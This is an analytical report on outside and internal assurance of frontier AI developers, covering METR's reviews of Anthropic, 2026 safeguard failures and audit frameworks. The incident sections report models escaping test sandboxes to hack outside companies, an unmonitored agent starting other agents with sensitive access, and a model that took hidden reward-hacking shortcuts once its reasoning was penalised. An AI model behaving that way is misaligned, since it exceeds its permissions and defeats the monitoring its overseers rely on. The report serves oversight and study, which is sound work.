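Much of a review's effect may come before it is published. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the published issues were new, so more than 11 of the original ones must have been removed, either because Anthropic dealt with them or because it persuaded METR to drop them. Unlike in Gujarat, there is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these problems Anthropic would have fixed without METR.

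### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

METR's largest study at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up AI development, and was published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

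Two of the figures look contradictory. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

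Both figures could be true, because the polls concern how much individual people get done and the index concerns how quickly finished models improve. For example, a research project might take 100 days, with 50 spent on staff work and 50 on waiting for computers to train and test models (the even split is invented). If AI sped up the staff work 12-fold, that work would take about 4 days, but the waiting would still take 50. The project would then take about 54 days, making it about 1.85 times as fast.

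They could also diverge because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who makes a chart in 10 minutes instead of two hours has worked 12 times as fast, but the chart may not be worth much. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

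METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the whole company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research had already questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings included, which the researcher thought very unlikely.

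Better measures of individual productivity also have problems. In an update on its experiment with software developers, METR (2026) reported that it was losing data on the people who used AI most and on the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so its estimate was probably too low. Output counts are also inconclusive. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies more than a doubling of researchers' effective output if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, though he notes that colleagues disagree with him.

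The benchmark figure is more reliable than the polls, but still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate also depends on the choice of tests. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks than the public index on which it is modelled.

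Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Unreleased models also changed the result. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it could include newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. By METR's estimate, the past year's progress would have taken 1.9 years at the old pace. The difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error, so it isn't strong evidence that the published one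 was wrong. But no outsider could have covered the unreleased models using public data, and this gap in coverage would grow if developers kept their best models internal for longer.

### One report in two versions

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the report Anthropic had issued in August. METR had read both the public version and a longer private one. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

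*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

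The public sentence was accurate for that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But with so much uncertainty, a difference of 0.03 is meaningless, and many readers would have pictured something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because it thought its own estimate was probably too high, which made "not yet" its honest best guess. Under the accountants' definition, though, a misstatement can be an omission, and Anthropic omitted that it might already have passed the figure it said it had not reached.

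METR could compare the sentence with the estimate behind it only because it had the private version. Someone who repeated Anthropic's tests on its public models would not have found the discrepancy.

### Four companies in one assessment

A risk report covers what its author chooses to discuss. METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It asked four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whether the AI agents they used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

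Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly capabilities were improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

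The companies had no right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The report concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to shut down.

This design avoids some of the problems with reviewing a developer's own document. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one product, so its assessment included models that the public could not use. It also did not have to rely on a staff survey written by someone else. However, METR both ran tests and drew the conclusion from them, which is the arrangement that worries ICAEW about direct engagements. If one of METR's tests measured the wrong thing, there was no second party to catch the error before METR reached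 its conclusion.

### What the companies could withhold

Confidentiality agreements gave the companies considerable power over what METR could publish.

| Work | The companies' powers | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the February Risk Report (May 2026) | Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto the whole review | Nothing |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Each company could redact or anonymise its non-public information, or leave silently before approving any of it | Some supporting detail, but nothing METR considered important, except where the report notes it |
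| METR's study of acceleration (November 2026) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto can matter even if nobody uses it. If a company would block one unfavourable review in three and no favourable ones, and METR wrote six of each, the public would see six favourable and four unfavourable reviews, with no sign of the selection in any of them. But METR had permission to say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wanted to end general vetoes, and Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's findings in a separate agreement for embedded evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

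The option to leave silently had no such safeguard. If a fifth company had joined the Frontier Risk Report and withdrawn after seeing its private report, readers would still have seen an assessment of four companies, which is the same problem as New York's "null compliance".

Redactions grew much heavier within about a year. In October 2025, Anthropic removed a few technical details from its pilot report and marked each removal. METR compared the two versions and judged that the company's reasons were legitimate and that it had balanced them reasonably against the public interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages for the November 2026 study, and that Anthropic withheld from the public most of what had persuaded METR. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress. In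 May, METR had recommended that Anthropic report this kind of evidence instead of relying heavily on surveys.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was studying. The second reason is serious, but it also suits the company, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed text it covers. METR could say that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it implies.

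Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. It withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Midway through the study, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

METR earns no fee from these companies, but it has reason to be careful because it can't do this work without access, and each company decides whether to grant access again. In that respect, access works much like the fee that a plant owner in Gujarat paid an auditor. METR is unusually open about this. It wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons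 between the companies. During the November study, a team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

All of these developers volunteered, so the record contains nothing about companies that refused, and those that agreed may well have been the ones with the least to fear. The record also depends heavily on METR, which wrote every assessment described here and later investigated an incident at OpenAI. Any kind of problem that METR tends to miss has probably been missed throughout. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with expertise that METR says it lacks, has published a pilot review of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, and by October 2026 it was examining the chapter on the same subject in the August report. But the two organisations looked at different chapters, so their verdicts can't be compared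 the way Plosser and Santos compared several banks' estimates for the same loan.

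## Incident reports: AI safeguards and metrics that misled their owners

METR's reviews mostly tested developers' arguments. In 2026, several failures also emerged in the safeguards and data that such arguments depend on. In each case, a company was wrong about how something it relied on worked. These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often safeguards fail, but they show what the companies believed, what was true and how the error surfaced.

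### A filter that blocked nothing

Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, on its models to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August in the second of its regular risk reports, *Risk Report* (2026).

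About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker.

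The cause was a label meant only for internal traffic. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the people who review suspicious conversations received nothing from the platforms. They could not tell an unfiltered platform from one with no misuse.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the 11-month security gap was open, and found the gap only afterwards. In February Anthropic had examined the evidence on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get harmful requests past a filter. It had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and contractors didn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

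Comparing the number of exchanges on the platforms with the number the filter had checked should have revealed the gap, which more tests of the filter's accuracy would not have done. The platforms carried roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. Whoever made the comparison would also have had to ask why so much traffic counted as internal. A company that uses a chatbot can do the same check by comparing the number of conversations on its supplier's bill with the number in its filter's log.

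### Looking for misuse afterwards

Once it knew about the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent on the platforms during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff then read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No manual reading reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 378 | A random 30 |
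| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful or harmless purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is probably right, but the red-teaming transcripts are a weak point. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. The job would have given the attacker access and an innocent reason to ask about weapons. If staff found no clear misuse in 30 of the 378 transcripts, there could still be, at 95% confidence, as many as 34 cases in the full set. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

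The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this by adding known dangerous conversations to the transcripts and counting how many the model finds.

### A penalty in the wrong place

AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. Google considers this monitoring one of its most effective safeguards, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

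A model rewarded for good results in training may learn to get them through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. Google penalised shortcuts in one training run, but the penalty accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

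How much the model's behaviour improved depends on what those last two percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, then out of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, it would have discussed about 89 and not mentioned about 11. Afterwards, it would have discussed about 35 and not mentioned about 20. The total would have fallen by 45%, but the hidden shortcuts, which a monitor of the reasoning can't see, would have risen by more than three quarters.

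If they are instead shares of all tasks, the hidden shortcuts more than tripled. The total would also have risen, unless the model had previously discussed a shortcut in more than 41% of its tasks. On either reading, someone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved more than it had, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

Google found the problem by counting shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention, which requires evidence other than the reasoning. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model, has sections on independent external testing, but an outside tester would have struggled to find the problem because someone who tests a finished model can't see where a penalty was applied during training.

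Anthropic disclosed related accidents in August, in which models' reasoning had leaked into the calculation of their rewards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The leaks affected an estimated 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier believed it had removed almost all such leaks but then discovered more, so Mowshowitz treats the percentages as lower bounds. In his reading, Anthropic thinks the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

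### Test environments that were not closed

Developers test how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets in an environment that is supposed to be isolated. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of such an environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Nobody had noticed for months, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached outside systems during testing. In September The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini models had left their test environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

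Before it looked for incidents of this kind, Anthropic would have counted none, though at least three had occurred. A routine spot check of the models' behaviour would probably have missed them. If the three incidents were spread across 141,006 test runs, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one.

Checking the environment would have been far more effective. Mowshowitz takes 141,006 to be the number of runs in which the model had unintended internet access, although it may only be the number that Anthropic reviewed. If he is right, checking whether any one of those runs was isolated would have revealed the problem.

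An internal team at OpenAI saw the models' unauthorised communication as early as late May, but nobody escalated its significance, according to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. More monitoring would not have fixed this, because OpenAI had the signal and failed to act on it, as JPMorgan's risk office did when it dismissed the $6.3 billion estimate. In the letter, Casar's office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an AI security firm, had also seen unusual activity before 23 July. House members first asked this in a letter of 10 August, which Casar's office published (2026), but according to the follow-up, Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

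Anthropic's incidents took place in environments that other organisations ran. Those organisations were involved as testers, and it seems that nobody independent had checked whether their environments were closed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it is asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. It has also extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents.

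In August, Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. It cited the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the estimate made sense by the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, because a mistake about test environments makes mistakes elsewhere in the argument more likely.

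METR investigated the OpenAI incident without payment. Such an inquiry can test a company's account, but it starts from an incident the company already knows about. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its claims are so far only allegations. But a court can order a company to hand over documents, whereas METR depends on what a company agrees to show it.

### How the failures came to light

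The companies made most of these discoveries themselves and published several of them, which is evidence in favour of internal checking. Anthropic's staff could search 133 million exchanges, and Google's could compare a model's reasoning with its actions during training. Few outsiders have access to either kind of record. Anthropic also published its August report even though it made the company's February report look careless.

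However, the companies often discovered failures late, and often because something unrelated drew their attention. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests because of what had happened at OpenAI. Three other failures in the August report surfaced in a similar way.

| What failed at Anthropic | What brought it to light |
|---|---|
| For several weeks, a few contractors could use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biology filters for about two weeks | A tip from outside the company |
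| For several model generations, misconfigured filters let in training data that they should have removed, including transcripts of models faking good behaviour | Staff were investigating worrying behaviour in a recent model |
| An AI agent that nobody was monitoring started other agents on computers with access to very sensitive resources | An agent accidentally deleted other jobs |

Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But none of the three failures surfaced through a routine check designed to catch it, and a similar failure that deleted nothing and prompted no tip could have lasted much longer.

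Outside review is not automatically better. METR also reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report cannot find a disconnected filter unless the report mentions it.

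Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the same chapter, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. In 24 minutes the model produced a review that called the chapter largely faithful but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported, because that part relied on a method of excluding data that had repeatedly failed. Anthropic accepted the criticism and published it. But Mythos 5 was not independent, since it is a Claude model and was judging Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. The chapter did have an independent reviewer, who was given little access.

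A METR staff member, an outsider with better access, tried to defeat the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. None was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about.

Anthropic wrote that the classifier gap had led it to believe in "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A developer can't estimate the number of unknown issues from one team's discoveries, but its directors could get an estimate by having two groups search separately. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose staff find 12 faults, outsiders who haven't seen the staff's list find 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists. The outsiders found half of the faults that staff knew about. If they were equally good at finding the rest, their 10 faults are about half of the total, which is therefore about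 20. Together the groups found 16, so about 4 remain. If both groups tend to look in the same places, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

The published incidents are a poor basis for comparing developers. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguards. Their silence is as hard to interpret as the silence of the New York employers who posted no audits. If customers and regulators punish developers more for disclosing failures than for staying silent, developers will have less reason to look for them.

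The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, provided Anthropic had not silently left out the worst of it. Readers know of at least one omission, an incident that Anthropic redacted entirely. Mythos 5's review had ranked it among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned. According to the review, the company could have published a more abstract version.

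## Dividing measurement from assurance inside the organisation

Anthropic discovered some of its failures only by accident or through a tip. A company can depend less on luck if it decides in advance which employees measure a risk, which ones question the measurements and which ones judge whether the arrangement works. The three lines model is the usual way to divide these roles.

### The three lines model

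The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which revised it in 2020. The board delegates the running of the company to managers and gives them money and staff. The first line consists of the managers who develop and sell products, and they are responsible for the risks those products create. The second line consists of specialists, for example in risk or compliance, who help those managers but also monitor and challenge them. Both groups belong to management. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both and reports to the board. Outside assurers can add an opinion.

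A product manager would be responsible for the filter's 99% figure, and someone on the risk team would question it. An internal auditor would then tell the directors whether the risk team had questioned it well enough.

The model's origins are obscure, but Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, places them in the late 1990s or early 2000s. It is now common, at least in Europe. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented it, including 96% of those at financial institutions.

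### Owners, challengers and auditors at an AI developer

Schuett wants every risk to have a clear owner. At a large technology company, the first owner would be the manager of an individual AI product, and at a research lab it would be the researcher who leads the project. Responsibility then rises through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting executive responsibility between two people, because this can dilute it. The owners identify the risks, test the models and put safeguards in place, so they also do most of the measuring.

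A chief risk officer leads the team that challenges risk owners. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that this person must not own any of the risks. Otherwise, the executive who is supposed to question a release would also be under pressure to meet its deadline. A legal team advises the people who make decisions about risk if it only writes opinions, but it is making those decisions itself if it can block a release.

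Schuett is wary of giving the role of challenger to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their job. Another reason for caution is that safety researchers at AI developers often build the filters and tests, so a safety team that built the biology filter would be challenging its own work.

The head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee. Its members are mostly outside directors who work part-time and depend on the executives for information. Internal audit gives them somebody who works at the company every day but doesn't answer to the executives. In 2023, Schuett found that big technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected AI's risks to society, and that medium-sized research labs usually had no internal auditors.

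*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2025 there was still little sign that anyone was giving assurance on how AI developers governed themselves or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. It builds on a 2024 paper in which Schuett argued that internal audit could cover risks that tests of single models miss. He also foresaw difficulties, including delays to releases and the challenge of staying independent in a company run by its founder. An auditor who reports to the board has little independence from a founder who dominates it.

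### What the auditors examine and how they get the skill

Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which internal auditors could work. An audit of the model would test whether the biology filter withstands skilled attackers. This would give the most direct evidence about the danger, but it requires scarce experts, and the results go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods.

An audit of the surrounding systems would check logging, access limits, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this, and their findings stay valid longer. These auditors might have noticed that Anthropic's contractor platforms were sending nothing to the people who review suspicious conversations.

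Auditing governance means finding out who can waive the 99% threshold and whether the board would hear about it. This is the cheapest work because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, but it can miss problems in the technology itself. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, when hackers exploited a flaw the company knew about but had not patched. They conclude that auditors should combine all three levels.

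Timing is a problem at every level. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. A developer releasing models at that rate would release three between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the annual cycle for governance and adding reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Software could also check some controls continuously, but someone would need to audit that software.

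A developer can get the necessary skill in several ways. It can hire its own auditors, but the people who best understand its models probably work on its safety team, and they would be judging controls they had recently helped to design. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period before such people audit their old team's work. The developer could instead outsource the whole function. This is quick, and outside firms know how to run an audit, but they know less about the technology, and the developer has to share secrets with them. Firms that also sell consulting have a conflict of interest.

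Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an in-house head of audit sets the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees. Companies can also change their arrangement as they grow. The British bank Monzo, for example, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The case for the mixture is plausible but rests on reasoning about trade-offs, because nobody has compared how many faults each arrangement finds at an AI developer.

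Whoever does the assurance work needs access to the evidence. Internal auditors are supposed to see everything they need, which at an AI developer could include system logs or even the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions for such material. If the company still refuses access, they say the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion.

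### How banks check their models

American banks have had detailed written guidance on this division of work for much longer than AI developers have. In banking, a model is a method for turning data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued after the financial crisis and usually known as SR 11-7, divides model validation into three parts.

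| Part of validation | What the validator does | In the filter example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examines the design, the assumptions and the evidence behind them | Asks whether counting single requests is right when attackers can reword them |
| Ongoing monitoring | Confirms that the model is still running as planned and still fits its use | Checks that the filter is still connected, including on products launched since the last test |
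| Outcomes analysis | Compares the model's output with what happened | Searches real conversations for prohibited requests that got through |

The last part is the hardest to apply to catastrophic risk, because there are few or no outcomes. The regulators partly addressed the problem of models with too little data by telling banks to pay more attention to those models' limitations and to keep senior management fully informed of them.

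The regulators' guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get things changed. According to the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a fuller version of the same guidance from another banking regulator, this requires incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when pay and promotion reward critical reviews. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Influence means that validators can restrict the use of a model and have senior backing.

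The FDIC also suggests looking for cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. Directors of an AI company could ask for a list of similar cases. If there are none after 40 reviews, either the developers are exceptionally good or the reviewers have no influence.

Users of a model also challenge it, but the FDIC warns that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a product manager who wants to launch will probably question a block rate of 90% but accept one of 99%.

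Under the guidance, internal audit evaluates whether the bank's management of its models is comprehensive, rigorous and effective, rather than repeating the validators' work. Auditors who carry out some validation should not take part in assessing the overall framework.

### Rigour or reporting lines

In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure".

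The change is smaller than it sounds, because the older guidance already treated independence as a means to an end and told banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. In the new version, effective challenge still requires expertise, standing in the organisation and enough independence to stay objective. Internal audit still evaluates whether the work is rigorous and generally doesn't repeat it.

The regulators loosened other provisions more, dropping the minimum of one review per model per year and the rule that kept auditors who validate models out of the overall assessment. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

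SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because the regulators consider both new and fast-changing. A bank's chatbot is therefore outside the guidance, although a conventional classifier that filters the chatbot's answers might be inside it. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), accepts that the old rules fitted such systems badly but objects that the regulators put nothing in their place.

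One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists assurance among the framework's six pillars and notes that the framework creates no new requirements.

Bankers and their advisers disagree about how much the reporting line should matter. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook* gives an industry view that outside or shared validators are defensible if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners. The London Whale case supports putting rigour ahead of the reporting line, because JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from the traders and still approved a faulty model after little testing.

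However, outsiders can find out who sets a validator's salary more easily than they can judge how rigorous the validator's work is. Validators may not be able to judge their own rigour either. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people who worked for one side badly underestimated how much this had biased their judgement. A validator who reports to the head of product could be thorough for years and then, without noticing, review the model that matters most to the company less strictly.

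The internal auditors at WorldCom, the telecommunications company that collapsed in 2002, uncovered its accounting fraud even though they reported partly to the finance chief behind it, who tried to delay their work. American Banker treats the audit department as a control that existed only on paper, which is odd given what the auditors found. Still, a company shouldn't rely on its auditors being determined enough to overcome a bad reporting line.

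The dispute is easier to settle if validators and internal auditors get different rules. A company can be flexible about where its validators sit in the organisation, provided internal audit judges how rigorous they are. Internal audit's own reporting line therefore needs firm protection. If the managers who own the model also decide whether the review was rigorous enough, a standard based on rigour gives the board little assurance.

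### Four official texts on the same division

Standards bodies and governments have also written down who should measure AI risk and who should check. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, covers the two activities in separate clauses. Under clause 9.1, the organisation decides what to measure, how and when. Clause 9.2 requires it to carry out internal audits at planned intervals and to select auditors so that the process is objective and impartial. But the audit results go to "relevant managers", who may be the people whose work the auditors examined.

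The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, separates the roles less clearly. It calls for regular "assessments and updates" that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The internal expert could therefore be a colleague from another team. The framework also allows the same person to assess a system and help update it, which means they would review their own work at the next assessment.

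The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the three lines model. Companies that sign it assign responsibility for overseeing the most severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance. Gomez and colleagues interpret this to mean that the board is expected to receive assurance, but the company can choose who provides it.

The most recent text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. National Law Review stresses that the one-page accord has no legal force. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers that companies promise: internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent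 board committee that receives reports from all of them.

| Text | Who measures | Who checks inside the company | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, by methods it chooses | Objective and impartial internal auditors | Relevant managers |
| NIST framework | The organisation | Experts who were not front-line developers, unless it uses independent assessors | Not specified in this passage |
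| EU Code of Practice | The owners of the risk, with support from others | Whoever the company makes responsible for assurance | The board or a similar independent body |
| White House Accord | The teams that run the controls | An internal team | An independent board committee |

The Accord has the clearest route to the board, but its second layer is weak. The internal team must establish that the controls are "operating as intended" and also ensure "that any issues are remediated". The second duty creates no conflict if the team only presses a control's owner to fix faults, but if the team repairs the control itself and then reports on it, it is reviewing its own work.

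The phrase "operating as intended" also leaves a gap. A filter that was never meant to cover an older product would pass the check. Somebody has to ask whether the intention was good enough, but no layer clearly includes that question. The signatories could still deal with both problems, because Kumari reports in *US AI accord* that they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

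### The filter, task by task

None of these texts is detailed enough to show a company who should do what about a particular figure. The table below does this for the 99% filter at a large developer.

| Task | What it involves | Who does it | What internal audit may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the metric | Decide what counts as a prohibited request and as a block | The filter's owner, with advice from the risk team | Criticise the definition, but not write it |
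| Measure it | Send 1,000 requests and count the blocks | The owner's test team | Rerun some or all of the requests |
| Validate it | Find out how well the figure predicts what a determined attacker could do | Validators who had no part in the definition or the test | Judge the validators' skill and independence, and repeat some of their work |
| Check its coverage | Compare the traffic the filter saw with all traffic on all products | The risk team, using records that the filter's owner doesn't control | Make the same comparison from the raw records |
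| Decide on it | Say whether 99% is enough for a release | The executive who owns the risk, within limits set by the board | Check whether the decision followed the rules |
| Fix faults | Retrain the filter or connect a missing product | The filter's owner | Test later whether the repair worked |
| Give an opinion | Tell the board whether all of this is adequate and whether people follow it | Internal audit | This is its own job |

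The company should settle the definition and the limits before anyone sees a result. Campos and colleagues propose pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, once a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous biology, development may continue only while its filter blocks at least 99% of prohibited requests. An executive who sees a result of 96% must then stop development or openly break the rule. Without the rule, the executive could decide that 96% had been the aim all along.

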